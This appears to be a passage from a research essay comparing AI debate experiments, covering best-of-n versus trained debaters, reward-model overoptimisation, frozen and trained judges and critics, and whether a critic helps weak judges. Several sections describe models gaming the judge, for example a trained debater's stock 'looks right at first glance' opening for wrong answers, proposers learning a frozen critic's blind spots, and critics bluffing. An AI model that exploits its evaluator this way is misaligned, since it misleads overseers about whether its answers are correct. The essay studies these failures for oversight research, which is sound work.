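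In the online discussion of the paper, one reader had expected "more persuasive" to mean that the researchers had trained the debaters against the judge, and thought the results would generalise much less far because they hadn't. Someone replied that best-of-n approximates reinforcement learning very well. Dan Valentine, a co-author of the paper, called it only a reasonable approximation of "moderate amounts of RL training". He expected actual training to optimise the debaters much harder and spread out their Elo ratings.

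The authors were also asked about human debaters with a language model as judge. They said that humans who knew the judge was a model would probably try many strange adversarial strategies, and that it wouldn't be surprising if these broke the link between persuasiveness and accuracy. Best-of-n is unlikely to find such strategies, because the model has to write one by chance before anyone can select it.

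An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose one argument in a thousand contains a phrase that sways the judge on any question. With 16 candidates, the phrase turns up in only 1.6% of choices, so nearly all of the selected arguments do without it. Now suppose the phrase wins often enough that each training step raises its odds by 10%. After 100 steps the odds have grown by a factor of

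$$1.1^{100} \approx 13{,}800,$$

and the phrase appears in 93% of arguments. To use it that often through selection alone, the debater would need about 2,700 candidates for every choice.

Training can spread good habits in the same way. If quoting the decisive passage wins debates, training will make the debater do it more often on every question. This is a reason to expect training to have larger effects than best-of-16, both good and bad, and only experiments can show which are larger.

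### How far each method moves the model

Comparing the two methods requires a measure of how much optimisation each applies. The usual one comes from work on reward models, which developers train to predict which of two responses a person would prefer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studied what happens when a language model is optimised too hard against such a predictor. Human ratings were too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human raters, and its "gold" scores counted as the truth. The researchers trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's preferences, then optimised language models against the proxies using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning. The gold score rose at first, but fell with enough optimisation.

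They measured how far each language model had moved with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If $\pi_0$ is the original model and $\pi$ the optimised one, the divergence is the average, over the responses $y$ that the optimised model gives, of how much more probable each response has become on a logarithmic scale:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right].$$

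Divergence is measured in nats. Zero means nothing has changed, and 1.8 nats means the optimised model's responses are typically about six times as probable as they were before optimisation.

For best-of-n, the divergence depends only on $n$, provided that no two candidates tie. In a very large pool of responses, let $u$ be a response's position in the ranking, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Arcadia Alignment's rank formula then implies that selection makes that response $nu^{n-1}$ times as probable as before. Averaging the logarithm over the selected responses gives

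$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\ln\left(nu^{n-1}\right)du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The divergence is 0.6 nats for best-of-4, 1.8 for best-of-16 and 5.9 for best-of-1,000. It grows so slowly that Gao and colleagues needed 60,000 candidates to reach 10 nats.

With $d$ as the square root of the divergence, they found that these curves fitted the gold score $R$ well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta\ln d).$$

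Here $\alpha$ describes the early gain and $\beta$ how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at $d = \alpha/\beta$, where the divergence is four times that at the peak. In the formula for reinforcement learning, the score returns to its starting value when the divergence is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times that at the peak.

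Proxies that were larger or trained on more data held up better. The size of the language model mattered less, since models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same divergence. This resembles Wang's finding that a judge's quality is a better predictor of how long it lasts than its lead over the proposer is.

These experiments used GPT-3 models and are now history, but more recent work has extended them. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how the achievable gain depends on the amount of preference data behind the proxy. In their mathematical model, the true quality of responses follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the dataset contains $M$ comparisons, a fraction $p$ of all responses suits any given prompt, and the optimised model stays within a divergence of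 $K$, then the average gain in true quality is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The second term appears because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt. Even someone who used the data perfectly could do no better than the best of those. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller proxies, a curve of this shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation. If $p$ is 1, increasing the data from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the limit by only about a quarter.

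The bound holds for any method of optimisation, including training, so past a certain point extra optimisation against the proxy can't yield more true quality. But the bound concerns the best possible use of the data, so it doesn't predict how much harm a particular method does beyond that point. It also gives no number for a judge that is simply a prompted language model, because nobody fitted that judge to a known set of comparisons.

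### Why the nats don't settle the question

Wang's proposers passed the lower threshold for judge hacking at roughly 5 to 16 nats, while best-of-16 moves a debater only 1.8 nats. These figures are not directly comparable, so the gap doesn't establish that Khan and colleagues' debaters stopped well short of the threshold.

The 1.8 nats are for a single choice. In Khan and colleagues' main debates, each debater made a choice in all three rounds, and the divergences add up to about 5.5 nats for the whole debate, which is already within Wang's range.

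A nat of divergence also represents less optimisation in reinforcement learning than in best-of-n. Best-of-n changes the model's behaviour only in ways the scorer prefers, whereas training also changes many features of the text that don't affect the score. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning took far more divergence than best-of-n to produce the same rise and later fall in the gold score. They conclude that divergence shouldn't be used to compare the two methods. By this reasoning, 5 nats of selection could be considerably more optimisation than 5 nats of training.

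Finally, the tasks differ. Wang's proposers wrote solutions to school mathematics problems without an opponent, while Khan and colleagues' debaters argued about a story against an opponent and had their quotations checked. The threshold at which one judge fails on one task is weak evidence of when a different judge will fail on a different task.

Gao and colleagues suggest the proxy's own score as a better yardstick for comparing best-of-n with reinforcement learning, since both methods are meant to raise it. On this scale the two looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning at first gained less true quality for the same rise in the proxy's score and later reached a higher peak. In debate, the nearest equivalent is how often an optimised debater beats its unoptimised self. GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16 did so 77% of the time, an advantage of about 210 Elo points, and trained debaters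 can be compared with that figure.

### Anthropic's trained judge

Researchers at Anthropic were the first to train debaters for this purpose, in 2023. Both the debaters and the judge were versions of Claude 2, and the judge couldn't see the QuALITY stories they argued about. Bowman's slides, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, report that judge accuracy rose from 73% to 78% and the debaters gained about 100 Elo points. The debater with the wrong answer also became more effective, but the system as a whole still got better at finding the truth. Because the researchers trained the judge too, this result supports the optimistic view less strongly than it seems to.

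In this version of debate, each side wrote one speech without seeing the other's. Each debater's reward was the judge's log-odds for its answer over the other, which was positive for the winner and negative for the loser. Meanwhile, the judge learned to use the speeches to predict the correct answers to about 1,600 training questions. A "blind" judge learned from the same questions without any speeches. The table shows both judges' accuracy on 500 new questions. The ordinary judge's accuracy is averaged over debaters of all strengths.

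| Training steps | Judge with speeches | Blind judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% |

Each row is a different version of the judge, and the figures are averaged over the debaters, so as far as we can tell from these numbers, the entire 4.6-point gain came from training the judge. The blind judge didn't improve, so the ordinary judge must have learned to read arguments better rather than learned which answers tend to be right.

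When the researchers plotted each judge's accuracy against the debaters' Elo ratings, they found no strong trend, though they thought more capable models might produce one. The lack of a strong trend explains why *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* describes the project as failing to show a significant increase in accuracy, even though Bowman reports a rise of 5 points. The rise is real, but it is little evidence of what happens when debaters train against a frozen judge.

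In the project's early runs, before the researchers began training the judge alongside the debater, the debater learned simple stylistic cues that swayed the judge. For example, it opened every argument for a wrong answer by conceding that the other answer might look correct at first glance, then said that a closer look favoured its own. Critics of best-of-n had this kind of trick in mind, since it requires no knowledge of the story and can be used on any question.

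Training the judge in parallel solved the problem, probably because a judge that trains on correct answers soon learns that this opening tends to go with wrong ones. This fix requires correct answers for the judge's training questions, and it can't be used with a frozen judge.

### An 8-billion-parameter debater

Arnesen, Rein and Michael ran the cleaner test in 2024, training the judge first, freezing it, and only then training the debaters. The debaters were a version of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, that can read long texts, and the judge was GPT-4-Turbo. As in Khan and colleagues' experiments, the questions were about a story hidden from the judge, and one debater defended the correct answer while the other defended the most tempting wrong one. Each debate had two rounds, and both debaters wrote their speeches simultaneously in each round.

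The untrained judge had two faults that would have spoiled the comparison. Its stated confidence bore little relation to how often it was right, so it was a poor source of rewards. It also sided with consultants 72% of the time, although they were right only half the time. The researchers fine-tuned it on human judges' verdicts from 1,611 earlier debates and consultancies. About 10% of those verdicts were wrong, but they included the human judges' confidence, and the model was much better calibrated after fine-tuning.

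In preliminary work with single speeches, the group had also looked for tricks by hand. They began and ended the wrong side's speech with a sentence that only restated the question and presented the wrong answer as correct. This raised the untrained judge's error rate by 10 percentage points but had no effect once the judge was fine-tuned. So this judge, like Khan and colleagues', had lost some of its most obvious weaknesses before the debaters could exploit them.

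The debater first learned to imitate other debaters. Most of its examples came from GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-32, the strongest setup in Khan and colleagues' study, so it learned from selected arguments before it trained on the judge's confidence. It then practised against itself. In each practice debate, one side wrote two versions of its first speech and, for each of these, two versions of its second. This gave four possible debates and three pairs of speeches to compare. A speech's score $C$ was the judge's average confidence in that side at the end of the debates containing the speech.

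Ordinary DPO would only record which speech in each pair scored higher. Arnesen and colleagues changed the method to take account of the size of the difference. If the two speeches score $C_0$ and $C_1$, the model learns to prefer the first with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma(C_0 - C_1)}},$$

where they set $\gamma = 7$ for debate. If the judge's confidence is 80% after one speech and 60% after the other, the target is about 80%. If it is 51% and 49%, the target is only 53%, so the model learns little from a difference that is probably noise. Ordinary DPO treats both cases as certain victories. The researchers tried several ways of using the judge's confidence, and all of them produced better debaters than ordinary DPO did.

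After two rounds of this, the trained debater beat its starting version 82.5% of the time. On 433 new questions, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the trained debater than with the starting version. Neither the judge's verdicts nor the debater's training used the correct answers in this stage. This is the first published case in which debaters trained against a frozen judge made it more accurate.

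The evidence for the improvement is weaker than the paper's p-value of less than one in a million suggests. Four per cent of 433 questions is about 17. Even if the judge had corrected 17 mistakes and made no new ones, a simple test with one debate per question couldn't produce a p-value that small. The calculation presumably counts several verdicts on each question, and these aren't independent. It probably also doesn't account for variation between training runs.

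The Elo formula suggests that most of what the debater learned helped it argue for true and false answers alike. Accuracy averaged 77% over training, and near that level a 4-point gain means that the correct-side advantage grew by about 40 Elo points. A win rate of 82.5% corresponds to a lead of about 270 points. This overstates the lead compared with Khan and colleagues' figures, because Arnesen and colleagues had each pair of debaters argue a question from both sides and combined the two results before naming a winner. Even if the true lead were only half as large, at 135 points, the debater would have gained about 155 points with correct answers and 115 with incorrect ones. The shared gain may come partly from clearer writing and partly from exploiting the judge.

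### What the trained debaters wrote

The researchers also trained a consultant with the same method and tested it in three ways. In single consultancy, the judge reads the case for one answer. In ensembled consultancy, it reads the case for each answer separately and the researchers average its confidence. In double consultancy, it reads both cases together, but neither consultant has seen the other's. The table gives judge accuracy averaged over all stages of training. A question counts as easy if the debater, before its preference training, chose the correct answer when allowed to pick which one to defend.

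| Format | All questions | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Double consultancy | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Debate leads single consultancy by 9 points. Hearing the case for each answer separately accounts for 4 of them, and reading the two cases side by side accounts for another 3. Debate beats double consultancy by only about 2 points, nearly all of them on hard questions. Accuracy rose with the debaters' skill on both easy and hard questions, which is encouraging because debate would be of little use if it helped only where the debaters already knew the answer.

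The judge did not become more accurate in any of the three formats as the consultant improved, although the consultant did become more persuasive. The judge sided with it 36% of the time at first and about 50% by the end. If accuracy stayed level in single consultancy, the consultant's win rate must have risen by about the same amount with correct and incorrect answers. Khan and colleagues' judge had become less accurate as consultants improved, probably in part because it tended to agree with whoever was speaking.

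The absence of a trend in consultancy, and so its contrast with debate, rests mainly on the two-speech experiment. With consultants trained to give only one speech, accuracy tended to rise with skill in single and ensembled consultancy, though not significantly. In the group's preliminary experiments, which also used single speeches but relied on different models and on best-of-n as well as training, accuracy rose with skill almost identically in debate and double consultancy.

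The speeches provide better evidence that debate training taught something useful. The trained debater quoted nearly twice as many words from the story as it had at the start of training. The consultant quoted 70% less, although this result was barely significant. By the end of training, 98% of the quoted material in its second speech had already appeared in its first. The debaters' win rates with GPT-4o as the judge, which had no part in the training, also had a correlation of 0.98 with their win rates under the trained judge, compared with 0.51 for the consultants.

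Arnesen and colleagues think that an opponent makes low-effort tactics less attractive. An unsupported assertion looks weak beside a speech full of evidence, but a judge who reads only one speech may not notice what is missing. This is a reasonable explanation of the difference, since the consultant used the same model, the same judge and nearly the same training method.

The debaters didn't learn to refute each other in any way that helped the judge. Verdicts were as accurate after one speech per side, when neither debater could reply to the other, as after two. The published transcript, in which the debaters argue over whether a family in a story is travelling as missionaries or to make money, suggests why. One debater quotes a character who talks about building a community, and the other quotes a grandfather who mentions his hundred million dollars. In their second speeches, each says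 the other has misinterpreted the character they quoted. That reply would fit almost any debate about a text, and since both sides use it, it probably doesn't help the judge decide which of them is right.

So training improved accuracy under conditions that fairly favoured debate. The judge no longer had some of its worst faults, and the training was short. It used about 15,000 pairs of speeches, collected in two batches, so only one batch gave the debater feedback on speeches it had written after preference training. A penalty also kept the debater close to the model it started from. Judging by win rates, training had probably not optimised it much more than best-of-16 optimised GPT-3.5-Turbo, and the experiment tests what Valentine called moderate training.

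DPO and similar methods also overoptimise when training goes further. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of true quality. Correcting for length, the most familiar quirk, didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse. Arnesen and colleagues' debater may therefore have still been improving when training stopped, and would have got worse with more. Opponents could delay or prevent that decline, but a longer run would be needed to find out.

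### Persuasion generalises more easily than mathematics

If a single trick works everywhere, persuasion should carry over to new questions better than knowledge does. Kenton and colleagues tested something close to this in 2026. They repeated two of their training runs with only 20% of the problems. The proposer was rewarded by the judge in one run and for correct answers in the other. They then compared rewards on the training problems with rewards on problems the models hadn't trained on.

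When trained on fewer problems, both proposers improved faster on the training set and did worse on new problems. The drop was much larger for the proposer that learned from correct answers. The one that learned to satisfy the judge kept most of its reward on new problems, though its accuracy fell. Kenton and colleagues conclude that convincing a judge, including by exploiting it, generalises more easily than solving problems. They suggest this is because a judge makes much the same errors on every question, while different kinds of problem need different mathematics.

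If they are right, removing most of the questions on which a judge is easy to fool may not help much, because a model could learn the trick from the few that remain and use it on all the others. Best-of-n learns nothing from one question to the next, so it would not reveal this problem.

Part of the result may have a simpler cause, though. A judge who accepts many wrong solutions makes any difference in accuracy look smaller. Suppose a proposer solves 90% of the training problems and 75% of the new ones, and the judge accepts 90% of right solutions and 50% of wrong ones. Measured by correct answers, the gap is 15 points. Measured by the judge's approval, it is

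$$(0.9\times0.9 + 0.1\times0.5) - (0.75\times0.9 + 0.25\times0.5) = 0.86 - 0.80 = 6 \text{ points},$$

although the proposer has learned no tricks at all.

Kenton and colleagues' main runs, which used all of the training problems, also suggest that exploitation of the judge doesn't fully explain the small gap between old and new problems. The gap was again much smaller for proposers rewarded by the judge than for the one rewarded for correct answers. This was true with or without a critic, even though the judge's verdicts were far more reliable with one. A small gap can therefore appear whether or not the model is exploiting the judge, so a developer who sees the judge's approval carry over to new questions still can't tell whether the model has learned mathematics or persuasion.

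## Does an optimised opponent protect the judge, or does any critic do?

A critic can give the judge information that the judge wouldn't have found alone, such as an input on which a program fails. A critic trained to win also puts pressure on the proposer, because it keeps looking for whatever weakness the current proposer has. The case for debate as a training method depends mostly on this pressure. If a model that is only prompted to criticise protects the judge equally well, most of the benefit comes from the extra information, and developers could skip the hardest part, training two players against each other.

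Leaving the critic untrained would have advantages. Two-player training is unstable, and trained critics have learned to bluff, which a frozen critic can't learn to do. But a frozen critic and a frozen judge together form one fixed scoring system, and a proposer can learn what the critic overlooks just as it learns what the judge overlooks. Kenton and colleagues suspect that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward will eventually find its flaws, however intelligent that source is. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* makes a related assumption, that verdicts improve with the debaters' skill as long as their ability to refute grows along with their ability to argue, but a frozen critic's ability to refute stays the same while the proposer improves.

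### Optimising each player separately

Arcadia Alignment's best-of-n method suits this question because it sets the strength of each player independently. They used 28 questions from three sources. LiveCodeBench contains competitive programming problems, ARC-AGI-1 contains puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids, and miniF2F-Lean contains statements to prove in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved each question in some attempts, but in no more than 60% of them.

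Sonnet 4.6 played both sides, writing 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. The main judge was Qwen3.6-35B, a weaker open-weights model, which was asked whether the solution was correct and answered "yes" or "no". Its score was the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

The calculation runs backwards from the end of the debate. If $J(a,c,r)$ is the judge's score for solution $a$ after critique $c$ and rebuttal $r$, two perfectly optimised players would arrive at

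$$\max_a\ \min_c\ \max_r\ J(a,c,r).$$

The proposer picks the rebuttal that raises the score most, and the critic picks the critique that leaves the lowest score after that rebuttal. The proposer then picks the solution with the highest score after both. Weaker players choose according to the best-of-n probabilities, and a critic with no optimisation gives all 50 critiques equal weight.

Without a critic, the effect of selecting solutions by the judge's score depended on the domain. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on the grid puzzles but fell on the programming problems while the win rate rose. Arcadia Alignment also describe judge hacking on the Lean proofs.

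Adding an unoptimised critic generally made the selected solutions more accurate, and on code and Lean it counteracted the judge hacking. Selecting the strongest of ten critiques made essentially no further difference in any of the three domains. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on code and the grid puzzles but lowered it on Lean, where the proposer won more often with worse proofs. Optimising the rebuttal also made no detectable difference.

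Debate may help only because it gives the judge more text than a solution does. To test this, Arcadia Alignment removed the other player and let the proposer think for as long as the longest debate. Debate still did better on code and the grid puzzles, but on Lean the extra thinking helped more. They also let the judge reason before its verdict on the programming problems. This improved results when there was no critic but changed little otherwise, so a critique from a stronger model helped more than extra reasoning by the weaker judge.

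The pattern was similar with other debaters and judges, and on 30 questions chosen at random from those that Sonnet sometimes got right. But these results are averages, and the effect of optimising the critic varied considerably between questions. It raised accuracy on five of the ten programming problems and clearly lowered it on one.

### When a stronger critic finds the flaw

Arcadia Alignment publish critiques from one problem where optimisation helped. In this problem, the program has to calculate the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point on a star-shaped network, starting from the centre. The network has $N$ arms, each $M$ steps long. The proposer guessed the formula $NM(NM+N-1)$, mainly because it gives the right answer, 20, for the sample case $N=M=2$.

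Two critiques tested the formula on two arms of length one, where it gives 6. The weaker critique also calculated 6, called the match accidental, and left the judge's score at 0.59. The stronger critique calculated 4 and claimed a counterexample, and the score fell to zero.

The right answer is 5. The first step takes the walk to one end. The other end is then two steps away along a line, and a random walk takes $2^2 = 4$ steps on average to get there. So the formula is wrong, but the critique that exposed it was also wrong. If the proposer's formula had correctly given 5, either critic's miscalculation would have looked like a counterexample.

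Choosing the most damaging critique therefore favours critiques that claim a counterexample, whether or not the claim is sound. This still helps if such claims are more common against wrong solutions. They probably are, because a mistake can produce a mismatch with any formula, but an accurate calculation can produce one only if the formula is wrong.

The problem where optimisation hurt is to buy two types of machine as cheaply as possible. The proposer's program uses a search that assumes the cost falls steadily and then rises steadily as the number of machines of one type increases, but rounding breaks this assumption. The strongest critique identified this flaw, but it included two worked test cases that the program handled correctly, and it ended with the claim that some other case could go wrong.

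A small failing case exists. Suppose the first type of machine processes 2 units and the second type 3 units, each machine costs 1, and the target is 9 units. With 0, 1, 2 or 3 machines of the second type, the total cost is 5, 4, 4 or 3. The program compares the costs for 1 and 2 machines, which are equal, then discards the option of 3 machines and returns 4 instead of 3. A critic that can't find a case like this can only express general suspicion, which is about as persuasive against a right solution as against a wrong one.

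Arcadia Alignment turned off Sonnet's private reasoning to save money, so the critic had to look for counterexamples while writing to the judge. It often proposed and withdrew several flaws before it found a real one, and by then the judge had good reason to distrust it. A critic that could reason first might benefit more from optimisation, because more of its strongest critiques would contain real counterexamples.

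### Averaging critiques or choosing the worst one

The "unoptimised" critic in this study is stronger than that label suggests, because each solution's score is an equally weighted average over 50 critiques. Extra critiques can give a better estimate of how a solution fares against a typical critique, or they can supply a more damaging worst case. A follow-up comment under Arcadia Alignment's post tried to separate these effects. With the same number of critiques, averaging had a large effect, but choosing the most damaging critique had almost none, except on the programming problems when the debate included a rebuttal.

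Averaging a judge's scores over many critiques can identify the right solution even when no critic is trying to win. Suppose a right solution scores 0.6 on average and a wrong one 0.4, but each score varies with the critique, with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the scores follow a normal distribution and each solution faces one critique, the right solution scores higher 68% of the time. Averaging over ten critiques per solution raises this to 93%, and averaging over 50 raises it above 99.9%. When averaging already ranks the solutions this well, choosing stronger critiques can improve the ranking only slightly.

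Choosing the most damaging critique works differently, and choosing from more critiques isn't always better. Suppose one in ten critiques of a wrong solution gets it rejected with a convincing counterexample, and one in fifty critiques of a right solution gets it rejected with a false counterexample.

| Critiques to choose from | Wrong solutions destroyed | Right solutions destroyed | Difference |
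|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2% | 8 points |
| 10 | 65% | 18% | 47 points |
| 200 | nearly 100% | 98% | about 2 points |

Moderate optimisation of the critic separates right from wrong solutions far better than a single critique does. With enough optimisation, though, the critic can make almost any solution look wrong, much like the trained critic that learned to condemn every solution. Whether optimising the critic helps depends on how far the experiment takes it, and on how much more often the critic finds real counterexamples than false ones.

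### Frozen critics in training

In 2026 Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary training runs that debates with frozen, prompted critics did about as well as the proposer-only baseline or worse. They infer that training the critic alongside the proposer is essential. In Arcadia Alignment's study, an unoptimised critic clearly improved on having no critic, so the two studies disagree about whether such a critic helps at all, as well as about how useful it is to train one.

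The result from the training runs deserves less weight than the word "essential" suggests. The paper reports it in part of one sentence, without figures or curves, and describes the critics only as models accessed through an API.

A frozen critic could fail for different reasons, which the accuracy curve would help distinguish. If accuracy rose above the baseline and later fell, the proposer probably learned to make arguments whose flaws the critic misses, which would support using an opponent that adapts. If accuracy never rose above the baseline, the critic's output may not have helped the judge, and a better frozen critic might have been enough.

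It is unclear why the proposer's accuracy held until the end of the successful runs, when the trained critic seems to have stopped improving about a quarter of the way through. Perhaps the critic only had to learn once how to write for this particular judge. Or perhaps it kept making small adjustments that blocked new tricks without raising its win rate. Freezing the critic at the point where it stopped improving and training a fresh proposer against it would show which explanation is right.

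### A critic that knew the answer but couldn't convince the judge

The critic's reward levelled off early, so Kenton and colleagues tested whether the critic could have learned more. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash as a fixed proposer and trained only the critic, this time using the answer key to determine its rewards.

In one version, the critic replaced the judge and earned a reward for correctly classifying each solution as right or wrong. It learned to do this reasonably well on new problems, so the model could recognise errors. In the other version, the critic earned a reward when the frozen judge reached the correct verdict after reading what the critic had written, and progress was slow.

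In the second task, unlike in ordinary debate, the critic has to support the proposer when the proposer is right, so it never gains from condemning a good solution. Even so, the critic struggled to turn what it could learn to recognise into better verdicts. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's feedback may have been too noisy or that its first impression may have been too hard to change.

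These explanations probably reinforce each other. Suppose the judge accepts a wrong solution 80% of the time after a vague critique and 70% of the time after an accurate one. If the critic's reward is based on eight votes, its standard error is about 14 to 16 percentage points, which is more than the 10-point difference between the critiques. The critic would need many attempts to learn that the accurate critique is better. It would learn this much sooner from a judge that changed its verdict readily.

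This weakens the idea that a trained opponent protects the judge by finding ever deeper flaws. Finding a flaw only helps if the judge acts on it, and Kenton and colleagues think it is much harder to learn to persuade the judge of the truth than to point out mistakes or exploit the judge's blind spots. Training against such a judge may therefore reward the critic for bluffing sooner than for being right.

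### What a weak judge can use

Elasky and colleagues studied when prompted critics help without any optimisation. Their main experiments used five pairs of models, each with a stronger debater and a weaker judge from the same developer, on programming problems and on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of grid puzzles. They compared debate with open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its own solution without a critic. Debate raised macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points in three of the pairs, depending on the pair and the prompt, and hardly changed it in the other two.

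The size of the critic's advantage over the judge predicted whether debate helped. Where it helped, the critic was better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge was when it read the solution alone. In the two pairs where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge. In all five pairs, the model was better at checking solutions than at writing them, so that alone wasn't enough for debate to help.

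The judge also had to check what the critic told it. In the successful pairs, judges with a critic did some checking of their own in at least 91% of their correct verdicts. The gpt-oss-20B judge checked in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. It usually relied on the critique and summarised it instead of checking it.

An update to *When does debate help a weak judge?* adds mathematics and reports results for eight combinations of models and subject. The table compares macro-F1 for a judge that sees only the solution and a judge that also sees one critique, which is the most relevant comparison for training.

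| Debater and judge | Subject | Solution only | With one critique | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | Puzzles | 0.719 | 0.896 | +0.177 |
| Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | Puzzles | 0.621 | 0.761 | +0.140 |
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | Code | 0.661 | 0.846 | +0.185 |
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | Mathematics | 0.641 | 0.709 | +0.068 |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | Code | 0.789 | 0.773 | −0.016 |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | Mathematics | 0.750 | 0.727 | −0.023 |
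| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.729 | 0.752 | +0.023 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Mathematics | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.000 |

By this measure, a critic clearly helped in four of the eight cases. The post counts five because it compares debate with a baseline in which the proposer also argues for its solution, and hearing that argument made some judges worse. On mathematics, for example, the gpt-oss judge scored 0.750 with the solution alone, 0.682 after hearing the proposer's defence, and 0.746 after a full debate, so debate mostly undid the harm from the defence.

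Even the successful judges may have relied on the critic more than their checking suggests. With the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall was about 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Problems that fool the critic are probably harder for the judge too, which explains part of the drop. But the post interprets much of the benefit as coming from the critic's better classification, which the judge likely accepts without real scrutiny.

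If the judge defers to the critic, the critic in effect decides the verdict. This works well while the critic has no reason to mislead. Once the critic is rewarded for getting solutions rejected, its easiest strategy is to exploit that deference. The same deference that lets a prompted critic help a weak judge could therefore make a trained critic dangerous, and an evaluation that doesn't train the critic would show only the benefit.

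### Does the critic have to be an opponent?

Elasky and colleagues let the critic agree with the proposer, and a commenter on the post objected that this "just sounds like a scaffolded grader". The commenter wanted tests of adversarial debate because scalable oversight needs it. The group replied that the setup is indeed non-adversarial and that they hope to train models in both kinds of game. In their cooperative version, players who agree would both score zero if their answer was right and lose points if it was wrong.

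The commenter is right that these results can't support the argument from adversarial pressure, but they do show how much a developer might gain without it. A critic that is allowed to agree has less incentive to invent flaws, so its disagreement is more informative. This could also explain why rebuttals made no difference to Elasky and colleagues' judges but improved selection on two of Arcadia Alignment's three sets of problems. Arcadia's critic had to attack every solution, including the correct ones, so the proposer had more false accusations to answer.

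Cooperation has some theoretical support. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier theory mostly analysed debaters who already know how the judge decides. In their model, the debaters have to learn this from experience over a series of questions. For each question, the proposer predicts an answer, the two debaters exchange arguments and the judge gives a verdict, but nobody reveals the true answer. Success is measured by the number of wrong predictions, with fewer being better.

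They prove that for some problems, adversarial debaters can never learn the right answers, while cooperating debaters can learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. This is plausibly because cooperating players can choose the arguments whose verdicts reveal the most about how the judge decides, whereas an opponent gains nothing by helping the proposer learn. The proof shows that such problems exist, but not that they are common. It also assumes that the cooperating players both want to find the truth, which may not be true of models trained on the judge's approval.

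Lechner and colleagues also show how sensitive this kind of learning is to the judge's errors. On problems where the best learner makes $d$ mistakes when every verdict is reliable, $k$ wrong verdicts can force any learner to make a number of mistakes that grows in proportion to $d \times k$. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the true labels except for $k$ corrupted ones, a good method makes only about $k$ mistakes plus smaller terms. With $d = 10$, twenty wrong verdicts could therefore lead to on the order of 200 mistakes instead of roughly 45. This worst case also applies to cooperating debaters, so removing the adversary doesn't make an unreliable judge safe.

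### What could reconcile the results

The most obvious difference between Arcadia Alignment's study and Kenton and colleagues' training runs is the amount of optimisation. Sonnet had not been trained to write solutions whose flaws Arcadia Alignment's critic would miss, whereas training against a frozen critic teaches a model to do this over many steps. Arcadia Alignment suggest that optimising the critic may help only after the proposer has begun to exploit the prompted one, and some of their accuracy curves were starting to bend downwards at the strongest settings. If so, both results would be correct, because a prompted critic would be good enough under light optimisation but not under heavy optimisation.

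The studies also differ in the number of critiques. Arcadia Alignment's study used 50 critiques for each solution. In Kenton and colleagues' main runs, the training code sampled one per solution, and the frozen-critic runs probably did the same. A single critique gives a much noisier reward. This noise slows learning and tends to average out over a long run, so it explains a weaker result better than one below the baseline.

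Elasky and colleagues' findings suggest that the critic's strength relative to the judge could matter just as much. Sonnet 4.6 was far more capable than their judge, which answered in one word. Kenton and colleagues' judge could reason at length and solved about two thirds of the problems on its own. If their frozen critics were no better than that judge at spotting errors, they would probably add little, even without any exploitation. A frozen critic also falls behind as the proposer improves, because the remaining errors are harder to find. Training the critic may help by keeping it more skilled than the judge, rather than by making it an opponent.

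Some of the tasks suit prompted critics better than others. On a programming problem, a single failing input proves the program wrong, and a critic without special training can sometimes find one. In Kenton and colleagues' competition mathematics, even a real gap in the reasoning didn't decide the verdict. The trained critic may have learned which objections this judge accepted, something a prompt alone can't teach.

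The disagreement about whether an optimised critic beats a prompted one may also be smaller than it looks, because Arcadia Alignment's null result is compatible with a useful effect. Suppose the benefit of optimising the critic varies between questions with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Averaged over ten programming problems, the standard error is then

$$\frac{20}{\sqrt{10}} \approx 6.3 \text{ points}.$$

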